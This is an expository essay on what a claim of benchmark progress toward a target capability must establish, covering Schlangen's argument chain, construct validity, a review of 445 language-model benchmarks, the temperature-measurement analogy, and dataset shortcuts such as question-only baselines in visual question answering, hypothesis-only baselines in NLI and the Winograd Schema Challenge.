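# What a claim of progress on a benchmark toward a target capability must establish

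## What does a claim of benchmark progress say?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. It consists of a task, which describes in general terms what a system has to do; a set of items, which are the particular questions or problems; and a scoring rule, which turns the answers into a number. Researchers give the same items to many systems, publish the scores and often rank the systems on a public leaderboard. Developers then cite a high score as evidence that a system has some ability, such as reasoning, language understanding or software engineering. That ability is the benchmark's target capability.

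Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of a task in which a system must continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 gets an error of 0, since each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it, and any other answer gets an error of 1. The score is the average error over all the items, so reporting it only describes how the system did on these sequences. Saying that the system is good at reasoning is a much broader claim, and the sequences alone are not enough to establish whether it is true.

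Benchmarks began with more modest aims. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency and one of the main funders of early AI research. Researchers had promised DARPA machine translation and object recognition within months or years, and its staff had trouble telling whether anyone was getting closer. In the late 1980s the agency turned to concrete problems, with public data for building systems and separate, unseen data for scoring them. MNIST, a later benchmark of this kind, asks systems to identify handwritten digits in small grey images. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. A high score on MNIST is taken to show that a system can read digits that look like those in MNIST, which is barely more than the benchmark tests. Claims about language models,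 the systems behind today's chatbots, go much further beyond what their benchmarks test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often equate a good result on a mathematics benchmark with a general ability for mathematical reasoning.

### From score to capability

Inferring a capability from a benchmark score takes an argument, which authors seldom write out. David Schlangen, a computational linguist, did so for language research, first in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) and then, focusing on benchmarks, in *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), later published as Schlangen (2021). He had noticed that in his field, one group introduces a task and a dataset, argues that it is challenging, and supplies a first model. Other groups beat that model, and then everyone moves on to the next dataset, usually without anyone explaining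 why this is progress or what it is progress toward.

Some tasks, such as translation, are useful in themselves, and customers can judge the results by that usefulness. A benchmark task has no such use and, in Schlangen's phrase, "must point beyond itself". He reconstructs the argument that it does so as follows. To be good at a task T, an agent must have a set of capabilities, C_T. Competent speakers also have these capabilities and draw on them whenever they use language, so C_T is a subset of C_L, the full set of a competent speaker's capabilities. A dataset D, which is a collection of items with their correct answers, exemplifies T. A model M scores well on D, so it has captured part of C_L, and the field has moved toward its goal, a model of competent language use. The same argument could be made for mathematics or programming, with C_L standing for the abilities of a competent mathematician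 or programmer.

People describe a task in words, such as "describe this image", which Schlangen calls the intensional description. The dataset is the extensional description, a finite list of inputs and correct outputs. The task can change when it is turned into an instruction for the people who collect the data. If the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, the instruction might ask annotators whether sentence B could normally describe any situation that sentence A describes well, which is not quite what a logician means by entailment. Schlangen distinguishes verifying a dataset, which means checking that its answers are correct, from validating it, which means arguing that it exemplifies the task well. A thousand accurate captions of giraffe photographs would pass verification, but they would exemplify only the task of describing giraffes, not that of describing images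 in general.

A dataset can also have a defect that no inspection of single items would reveal. Suppose the task is to look at a picture and judge whether a statement about it is true. Suppose also that, in the dataset, all the statements that mention giraffes are true and all the others are false. A program that searches each statement for giraffe words then gets every item right without opening a picture. All the answers in the dataset are correct, and the program's perfect score is real, but the premise that D represents T is false, because T involves looking and D can do without it. Schlangen draws a general test from this: withhold information that the task ought to need, and see whether a model still does well. (Models without the pictures did do well on the first large dataset of questions about images, and other researchers then built a less biased one.)

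The usual statistical safeguards do not detect this flaw. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a score on the test items is a good estimate of the score on new items of the same kind: the test items are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The giraffe dataset can meet all of these conditions, and the giraffe-word program will also get new items right if they are drawn by the same faulty procedure. A study of human test-takers might not expose the flaw either. As Schlangen notes, people might be unable to pick up such correlations, so they would need to look to answer items that a machine can answer without looking.

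The claim that T requires C_T faces a more serious version of this problem. The giraffe program reveals a flaw only in D, which a better dataset would fix. But if a system could do T itself, on any fair set of items, without C_T, no new dataset would repair the argument. For example, a pocket calculator adds long columns of figures without whatever understanding of numbers a child needs to add them.

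A claim about what a task requires is also of little use unless it could turn out to be false. Schlangen, following the philosopher Karl Popper, ranks such claims by their precision. "Task T involves the capability to do task T" is true of every task and supports nothing. "Task T involves the capability to compute the syntactic structure of a sentence" might be wrong, so a linguist could learn something from success at T. But a claim of this kind needs terms from a theory of the domain, and Schlangen remarked in a talk on the paper that justifications of tasks use the language of psychology and linguistics without the theory. In a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites, more than half relied on a contested definition of the concept or had no definition at all.

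Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, object that Schlangen's analysis assumes people broadly agree on what a task is. Two researchers may both say "question answering" while one means finding information in the open world and the other means reading a passage and answering from it. They may then disagree about whether a benchmark is good even if its makers made no mistake, because each has a different T in mind, and with it a different C_T. This complicates the chain but doesn't refute it, because each researcher still needs all the links for their own version of the task.

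Even with T and C_T settled, the capability has to belong to the wider competence that people care about. A question about an image may be hard only because the image is blurred, and a system that gets better at such questions may have improved at restoring images, which is no part of knowing English. More often the capability does belong, but the task may require only part of it. Schlangen asks whether "c as required by T" is all there is to a capability c (exhaustivity), and whether a model can acquire c apart from the rest of the competence without damaging the rest (separability). Suppose the questions ask how many bicycles are in a picture, and the answer is never above five. Counting to five is part of counting, but a model of it may be useless for the rest. If C_T is a subset of C_L, a system without C_T lacks something that competent speakers have, but a system with all of C_T may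 still lack most of C_L.

Finally, what M learned must be usable on other datasets. Schlangen calls this transferability and notes that it is strictly a property of models, not tasks. If success on D reflects the task, he predicts that the same type of algorithm, trained afresh on another dataset D′ for the same task, should learn that one too. His stronger prediction is that the model trained on D should do well on D′ with no further training. The giraffe case shows why the stronger prediction matters. An algorithm that is good at finding accidental regularities might find a zebra regularity in the next dataset and pass the weaker test, but the trained giraffe detector would fail as soon as giraffes stopped predicting the answer. In 2021 Schlangen judged that the field was making enormous progress on models and had collected better datasets for many tasks, but was doing less to study what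 success at one task implied for another. Researchers have since begun to measure this directly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such arguments to a bridge, an image they take from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing. Each inference is a span, and one failing span may be enough to bring the conclusion down, however sound the others are. So more evidence for a strong inference does little for a claim that also depends on a weak one. A larger test set, for instance, makes the score more precise but doesn't fix a weak inference from the score to the capability.

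### Three claims in one number

Suppose a team reports a score of 80% on a benchmark of questions about images, where the best earlier system scored 75%. Readers could conclude that the top score rose, that the team's method is better than competing methods, or that AI systems have become better at understanding images.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, distinguishes much the same claims in research on image restoration and enhancement. He defines benchmark progress as an improvement in a metric under a fixed dataset and protocol, method progress as a better technique under stated conditions, and problem progress as a better understanding or solution of the real problem that the benchmark represents. For a benchmark with a target capability, problem progress corresponds to an advance in that capability. Qiu accepts that benchmark progress can be evidence for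 method progress, and method progress for problem progress, but holds that neither inference is automatic.

The five points in the example may come from a better method, or equally from more training data, more computing power or longer tuning against this particular test. Qiu therefore sets out a series of increasingly strong claims, each of which needs new evidence: (1) the outputs obtained a stated score; (2) the method beat specified rivals under matched conditions; (3) the proposed idea, and not some other difference, produced the gain; (4) the gain survives changed conditions and independent tests; and (5) the real problem is nearer to a solution. He says a leaderboard normally establishes at most the first two.

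The ranking of models can hold up on new data even when their error rates do not. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when other researchers rebuilt the data of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, by a procedure that mirrored the original one, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. The capability can also advance while scores stand still or fall. Qiu's example is a method that gives up a fraction of its benchmark score in return for coping with unfamiliar cameras. Schlangen counted better datasets and better tasks as progress alongside better models, and this kind of progress can also lower scores. If a sound dataset replaces the giraffe dataset, the giraffe program's score will collapse, even though the field will be better off.

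### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call an attribute of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the construct, or, for a benchmark, about the target capability. The classic article is by Cronbach and Meehl (1955). More recent work on AI, such as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), treats construct validity as the general question and several narrower kinds of validity as evidence on it:

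- Content validity: the items cover the whole of the capability, and not only the part that is easy to test.
- Predictive validity: the score forecasts a result outside the test, such as performance in actual use.
- Convergent validity: the score goes up and down with scores on other tests of the same or closely related capabilities.
- Discriminant validity: the score does not go up and down with tests of capabilities that ought to be unrelated.

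A convergent check would probably catch the giraffe program, which would do no better than guessing on most other image tests. But the check is only as good as those other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, in this way, so a new benchmark may be compared only with others of unknown quality.

On the prevailing view, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, not of the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Measurement to Meaning* with a system that answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One might conclude that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Both conclusions rest on the same 75% score, but the second needs far more support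 because expert reasoning includes much that olympiad problems leave out. The first may need more support than they allow, since the olympiad is a contest for school pupils and does not presuppose university mathematics. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, yield an inference I. A larger inference requires more assumptions.

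The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a stricter standard, that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben agrees that a score alone is not enough, but he thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in certain patterns. He would define a capability by its relations to other capabilities, and then check whether scores follow those relations.

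### Testing a learner and training one

The comparison with psychological tests is limited because a person who takes an intelligence test already functions in the world and was not created to take it. Computer hardware benchmarks are similar, since engineers run a known workload on a machine that has other uses. In the language research that Schlangen described, however, researchers trained the model M on one part of the benchmark's dataset D and tested it on another, and M often had no use outside D.

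Schlangen argues that this changes the question the experiment can answer, from how far a system possesses capability c to how far an algorithm can learn c from dataset D. A good score then shows that D contains the information needed to do T, as D exemplifies it, and that the algorithm can pick this information up. That is a worthwhile result about algorithms. Machine-learning researchers had long tested theirs on mixed collections of data, from flower classification to credit records, without assuming that the datasets were connected. They therefore didn't need the links of the chain, but language researchers did, because they took all their datasets to show facets of a single competence.

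Benchmark testing has since become more like intelligence testing again. People now give a general-purpose model a plain-language instruction, often with a few examples, and it attempts the task without being trained for it. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, describes this as finding a function in the model where researchers previously had to teach one. Like a human test-taker, the model exists before the test and can do other things. But its training text may have included the test items or others very like them, and Schlangen leaves open whether a good result comes from memory, interpolation between similar examples or real generalisation. He imagines a model that does equally well on mathematics questions for ten-year-olds and for seventeen-year-olds, and asks what this would tell us about how it gets its answers. We would expect a pupil to score lower on the harder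 paper. If a model doesn't, the inferences examiners usually draw from people's scores may not apply to it.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, boils the matter down to what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match. Schlangen's chain and the distinction between kinds of progress allow more particular questions:

- Which capability does the claim name, and is the description precise enough for the claim to be false?
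- Why would a system need that capability to do the task, and how else might it succeed?
- What makes the task hard, and for whom?
- How much of the score comes from the capability, and how much from preparation for the test or the conditions of the run?
- Does the gain appear on other tasks that call for the same capability?
- What would count as solving the benchmark, and did its authors have more than a score in mind?
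- Is an inference to a capability needed at all, or is the task itself what people want done?

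## How exactly must the target capability be specified?

A claim about what a task requires must be precise enough that an experiment could show it to be wrong. "Translation requires the ability to translate" fails this standard because it is true by definition. "Translation requires computing the syntactic structure of a sentence" meets it, since a researcher could scramble the words of the input sentences and see whether the translations get worse. If a system translated just as well as before, that would be evidence against the claim. If such tests fail to refute the claim, success at translation becomes evidence that a system can compute syntactic structure, which summarising or answering questions may also require.

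Most justifications of benchmarks fall between these two, as the examples in *Targeting the Benchmark* show. The 2015 paper that introduced visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, argued that open-ended questions "require a potentially vast set of AI capabilities", including common-sense reasoning. Williams and colleagues, who in 2018 introduced a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, named quantification, coreference, tense, belief and several kinds of ambiguity. Their list is the better specification because a linguist can define quantification and write sentence pairs that test it, such as "not every student passed" and "some student did not pass". To do the same for common sense, someone would first have to decide what it covers.

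Besides precision, Schlangen asks whether the capability can be separated from others and whether the task covers all of it. Quantification is hard to separate from negation here, since the sentences about students involve both, and a system that gets the pair wrong may have failed at either. The dataset would also cover quantification incompletely if it had many sentences with "every" and "some" but none with "most" or "exactly three". These faults are less serious than emptiness because they only narrow the conclusion that a score supports.

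### From a word to a definition

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a four-level procedure for turning a loose word into a usable definition, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by the word. The second, the systematized concept, is one explicit definition chosen from those meanings, together with the observable signs that would count as evidence of it. The third level is the instruments, such as test items, scoring rules and annotator guidelines, and the fourth is the measurements.

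Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeaning means. A researcher might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is then the number of times these patterns occur. At this stage nobody has hired an annotator or written any code, so people who know the subject but not machine learning can still object. They might notice that the list omits common slurs or calling people with disabilities "inspirational". Once the definition exists only as a scoring program, few such people can examine it.

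According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a benchmark without first defining the concept precisely. The choice of problems then defines it by default. Mathematical reasoning is one such concept, and even education specialists disagree about what it is. The MATH paper, which introduces a benchmark of competition problems, describes its subject in terms of problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper, whose problems are much harder, discusses AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. If one model scored higher on MATH and another scored higher on FrontierMath, no one could say which reasoned better, because nobody has settled whether the two benchmarks measure the same ability.

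### What 445 benchmark papers did

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 benchmarks that *The Benchmark Trap* cites. The review started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). Of these, 2,189 matched a search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model". The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were not about capabilities, reported no test results or needed audio or video, which left 522. On 50 articles that people had also labelled, its F1 score, which penalises both wrongly dropped and wrongly kept articles, was 84%. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

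Most articles had one main reviewer. For a random sample of 46 that the team reviewed twice, the average agreement was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer about 76% of the time. This moderate agreement matters more for some findings than for others, since two readers will probably agree on whether a paper reports a statistical test but may well differ on whether its definition of reasoning is widely accepted.

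Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Multiplied out, about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a contested one and 22% had none. (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, a summary for general readers, write that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which fits these figures only if most contested definitions count as unclear.)

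A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. No definition of "harmlessness" will satisfy everyone, but stating one lets readers check whether it covers the case they care about. The 61.2% of benchmarks in the review that treat their target as a composite of several abilities are more worrying if they report only a total. One measures "agentic capabilities", which include recognising what a user wants and producing output in a set format. Two models with opposite strengths could get the same total on such a test.

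Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. That count is generous, since it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. About 35% compared their benchmark with others on similar phenomena, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so these percentages may not hold for the tests in a developer's product announcement.

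Bean and colleagues recommend that authors (1) define the phenomenon precisely and in terms of what they will measure, (2) state its scope, including what they leave out, and (3) identify its parts and measure each separately. Where a field has no agreed definition, they suggest a negative one, such as "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". A negative definition is still useful because it identifies some explanations of a high score that don't count as reasoning, and a researcher can test for them.

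A definition also shows which other abilities a benchmark should control for. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can itself be difficult for a model. If formatting isn't part of the target capability, the authors should test it separately or allow retries. If items require world knowledge that the benchmark isn't meant to measure, the authors should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores.

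Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Its makers say that the problems use basic arithmetic and are useful for probing informal reasoning, so both the task and the phenomenon are clear. They also attribute the difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked them to estimate how much each problem relies on reading and how much on reasoning. Scores may also differ because of testing conditions, since the makers gave their own model a calculator but the benchmark doesn't require one. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school math problems, but ask for more clarity when people use it to measure logical reasoning.

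### Criterion and construct

Some claims about a model don't require defining a hidden ability. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which people can observe directly (such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook), from claims about a construct, which they can only infer (such as mathematical reasoning). The evidence a claim needs depends on which of these it is about.

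The simplest case is a claim about exactly what the benchmark measures. GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Anyone who claims that a model can answer questions of this kind must show that GPQA covers the three subjects fairly. If the claim extends to other settings, for example to differently worded questions, they must also show that the result holds there.

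A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence linking the benchmark to that criterion. If someone claims that higher GPQA scores predict higher marks in doctoral qualifying exams, the natural check is to give models both tests and compare the results. The exam marks are observable, so the comparison can settle the claim without a theory of scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues draw this point from Lissitz and Samuelsen, two theorists of educational testing. If accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, the olympiad is a valid test for that purpose, even if people disagree about whether it measures reasoning or pattern recognition.

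This option is not available when the claim is about the construct itself, such as "GPQA shows general reasoning". Such a claim needs convergent, discriminant and structural validity as well as coverage and generality. Structural validity means that the parts of the test relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts. Discriminant validity here means distinguishing reasoning from memorised facts. GPQA began to address it by testing people from outside each field who could search the web, but their time limit may have added a difficulty unrelated to reasoning.

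Take a developer whose model gets 95% on GSM8K and who announces that "the model reasons mathematically". The sentence could mean at least three things, each harder to support than the one before:

1. *The model correctly answers about 95% of grade-school word problems.* The developer needs problems that cover the usual range of grade-school arithmetic, and new ones that were not in the training data. Bean and colleagues note that scores have dropped significantly on newly written problems similar to GSM8K's, probably because models had met the originals in training. The developer also needs enough problems. With 1,000 of them, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way (at the usual 95% confidence level), and with 100 the margin is about 4.3 points.
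2. *Models that score higher on these problems make fewer mistakes in a small firm's accounts.* This needs everything above, plus results for many models on both the problems and real accounts. The models must also differ enough. If all of them score between 94% and 97%, the problems may show no relation to the accounts even if one exists. No definition of reasoning is necessary.
3. *The model has mathematical reasoning, meaning that it works out unfamiliar conclusions from stated premises, by steps that would still work if the numbers or the story changed.* Here the developer needs separate tests of the parts, such as turning a story into an equation and choosing the next step, and a prediction of how results on them should be related. Scores should agree with other measures of the same ability, such as mathematicians' ratings of the model's proofs. And the developer has to show that reading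 comprehension, calculation and memory don't account for the result.

The third claim can be refuted because it includes a definition. If the model's accuracy fell sharply when someone changed the names and numbers in the problems, the claim would be false as stated. Razeghi and colleagues found a warning sign of this sort in 2022, when they showed that scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Wallach and colleagues cite this finding as a threat to the validity of mathematics benchmarks. Someone who had claimed only that "the model reasons", without defining reasoning, could have replied that this was how the model reasons.

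### Must the definition come first?

Freiesleben wants researchers to have a theory of a capability before they write a test for it. He notes that psychologists consider it bad practice to design a test directly for something as complex as reasoning, because the test is likely to miss part of it. He proposes starting from a nomological network, a map of how a capability relates to particular tasks and to other capabilities. For reasoning, he borrows one from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which treats reasoning as a weighted combination of tasks such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning. Reasoning should correlate with working memory and, in Freiesleben's example, be independent of emotional intelligence. François Chollet also defined intelligence before he built his benchmark ARC-AGI.

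The history of temperature suggests that a science can also start with measurement. People built thermometers long before they had a theory of heat that explained what thermometers measured. They faced what the philosopher Hasok Chang, in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), calls the problem of nomic measurement. They needed a trustworthy thermometer to know whether a liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, but they couldn't trust a liquid thermometer without already knowing how its liquid expands. The choice of liquid made a practical difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives Chang's comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

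No definition of temperature available at the time could have settled which thermometer liquid was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Chang argues that the concept and the instrument improved each other in rounds, a process he calls epistemic iteration. People began with a rough ordering of things from cold to hot. Early instruments made this ordering more consistent, which made the concept more precise. Scientists could then test predictions about heat more exactly, and the results helped them build more stable standards. They didn't have to settle what temperature is before working out how to measure it.

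The clearest application of this to AI is an essay by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* starts by observing that many things seem to go together: fire makes objects feel hotter, snow makes them feel colder, and ice melts when it warms up. This suggests a common cause, so one should devise several different ways of measuring it and see which of them agree. Agreement between instruments of different design is evidence that they measure one real property, and the property should be called "temperature" only once there is such evidence. The essay contrasts this with naming a property first, such as consciousness, and then searching for what the name refers to.

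Mariam Thalos goes further in *The Logic of Measurement* (2023), arguing against Chang that one can establish that a quantity is measurable, and on what kind of scale, independently of any scientific theory about it. But this requires suitable operations, like those that people perform with measuring rods. By contrast, one can number a set of flavours that merely differ from one another, but averaging the numbers would be meaningless. By this standard, being able to count and average correct answers on a benchmark doesn't show that amounts of reasoning can be counted and averaged.

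There are several objections to the analogy with temperature. The essay itself concedes in a footnote that AI capability is harder to measure, because the result depends on which tasks are included. If one model is better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin, it is hard to see what single number could rank them. It is also unclear whether to measure the model alone or together with the software around it. Another footnote allows that instruments may agree because they track different properties that rise and fall together over the range observed so far. This is a serious possibility for benchmarks, since larger models trained on more data tend to improve at many unrelated things at once. The same problem affects statistical models that extract a common factor from many scores.

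Some concepts may also never be standardised as temperature was. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use the term "Ballung" concepts for ideas such as poverty, which are too many-sided for a single scale and need different measures for different purposes. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* similarly argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, cannot be standardised. Reasoning may be more like poverty than temperature. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova's criticism of happiness research also applies here. She argues that psychologists could justify their questionnaires by showing that they fit a theory of well-being, but many avoid the theory and rely on what respondents already believe happiness to be, so checking validity becomes a technical exercise.

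The two sides agree that revision is necessary. Freiesleben expects researchers to revise both the network and the benchmarks as results come in. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests or the theory could be at fault, and he would usually suspect the tests first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature. Wallach and colleagues also say that in practice definitions and instruments need several rounds of adjustment. So a provisional definition is enough to begin with, provided that it specifies which other measures should agree with the new one and which should not. But the history of temperature doesn't justify using the name of the capability before anyone has made those comparisons. A team that followed the METR essay's approach would call its benchmark a test of grade-school word problems, and would call it a test of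 reasoning only after quite different tests of reasoning had ranked models in much the same way.

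## How can a system do the task without the capability?

A person has to look at a photograph to know which sport it shows. A machine-learning system can instead guess from roughly how often each answer was right in half a million earlier questions, which it can extract from its training data but nobody remembers. So a task that requires the target capability of people may not require it of machines. A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without using the target capability.

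Bayes' rule shows how much a shortcut weakens the evidence. It gives the probability that a system has c once it has passed a test:

P(c | pass) = P(pass | c) × P(c) / [P(pass | c) × P(c) + P(pass | not c) × P(not c)]

Suppose 500 of 1,000 systems have the capability c, and 95% of those, or 475, pass the test. If only 5% of the other 500 pass, that adds 25. Then 475 of the 500 systems that pass have c, and a pass raises the probability that a system has c from 0.5 to 0.95. But if a shortcut lets 60% of the systems without c pass, that adds 300, and a pass raises the probability only to 475/775, or about 0.61, so passing is weak evidence of c.

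Making the test more reliable for systems that have c hardly helps. Even if all 500 of them passed, the probability would rise only to 0.625. Raising it further would require lowering the pass rate among systems without c.

Nobody can sort real systems into those that have the capability and those that lack it, but a researcher can build one that certainly lacks it by withholding information the capability needs. For example, a program that never receives the pictures in a picture-understanding benchmark can't be understanding them, so it must get any correct answers some other way.

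### Questions without pictures, conclusions without premises

The first large dataset for visual question answering had about 614,000 questions on 204,000 photographs. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes how often a program could answer correctly without seeing the photograph. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answered "yes" scored 87%. The answers were this predictable because people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they asked about a clock tower mostly when there was one.

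A model that always gave the most common answer in the dataset scored 27.4%. A model trained on the questions alone scored 48.2%, and the winner of that year's competition, which also had the pictures, scored 60.4%. A model could therefore have earned about four-fifths of the winning score without seeing the pictures.

The blind model relies on the link between a question's wording and its answer, so making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not have fixed the problem. The same question must have different answers for different pictures. For each picture and question, Goyal and colleagues therefore showed workers 24 similar pictures and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that doesn't use the picture will give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions.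 A picture of a banana that isn't yellow, for example, is hard to find. The new dataset had about 1.1 million picture-question pairs.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the old models on the new data, the winner fell from 60.4% to 54.2% and the question-only model from 48.2% to 41.4%. The winner's lead stayed at about 12 points, so it had been using the pictures to some extent all along. After training on the full new dataset, the two models scored 59.1% and 43.0%, which widened the lead to 16 points, though more than half of the winner's recovery came from the larger amount of data. Models could still exploit patterns in the questions after the rebalancing, since the question-only model scored 43.0% while a constant answer scored only 24%.

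Language inference has the same weakness. A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a language inference dataset, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label 67% of the time, against 34% for always choosing the most common one. On MultiNLI, a later dataset by Williams and colleagues, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, against about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

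The workers had fallen into habits. To contradict a caption, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a sentence that followed from the caption, they replaced "dog" with "animal" and removed exact numbers. For one that might or might not be true, they added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. The instructions probably encouraged these habits, because their example caption had two dogs running through a field, and the sample hypotheses mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick.

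Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into those the blind classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second score is still about twice what guessing would produce, so the model had learned more than these cues. Deleting the easy items can create a new cue. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that the sentence is *not* a contradiction.

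Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, about the roles that people and things play in an event, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%. It found no shortcut on the other four. On one of these, a set of pronoun puzzles, it scored 49.95%, which is chance. But the best published system that read both sentences scored only 49.5%, so the failure to find a shortcut there means little, because a more capable model might find one.

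Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that never saw the premises could also label hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked well on those of other models, so the models may write in similar ways.

It is easy to read too much into results from tests that remove the pictures. If a model scores well without them, the items can be answered without pictures, but a model that has the pictures may still use them, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from a patient's age may still look at the scan. If the score collapses without the pictures, the test rules out shortcuts through the text alone, but the model could still be using a shortcut in the picture, such as identifying a sport from the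 colour of the ground.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge was an attempt to exclude shortcuts in advance. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He disliked that test because it rewards deception and evasive small talk. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. The system sees one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, and decides what the pronoun refers to.

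Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), explain why they thought statistics would not help. Any clue outside the special word, such as word order or which noun is nearest, points to the same answer in both sentences. That answer is right in only one of them, so the clue is no more accurate than a coin toss. They also tried to choose special words with no stronger tie to one candidate than to the other. They rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant. They replaced a racing car with a delivery truck because racing cars and speed often appear together in any large collection of text. They called the result "Google-proof". In the councilmen example, they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two verbs could flip the answer.

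Some colleagues were sceptical from the start. In an email of February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without addressing language understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem.

For some years, no system did well on Winograd schemas. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on the only contest ever held, at an AI conference in 2016, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. To win the $25,000 prize, a system had to score at least 90% in two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Good schemas are hard to write (Davis managed about three an hour), so the first round used 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published prose. Four teams entered six systems. The best scored 48%, or 58% after the organisers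 corrected a punctuation problem in the input files, and none reached the second round.

A language model can take the Winograd test by replacing the pronoun with each candidate and choosing the more probable sentence. On the standard set of 273 sentences, one model that did this scored 63.7% in 2018. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, a model by Vid Kocijan scored 72.5% in May, and another model scored 90.1% in November. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without any training on the task, although its training text had included some of the questions. In most studies, people score 92% to 96% on Winograd-style sets.

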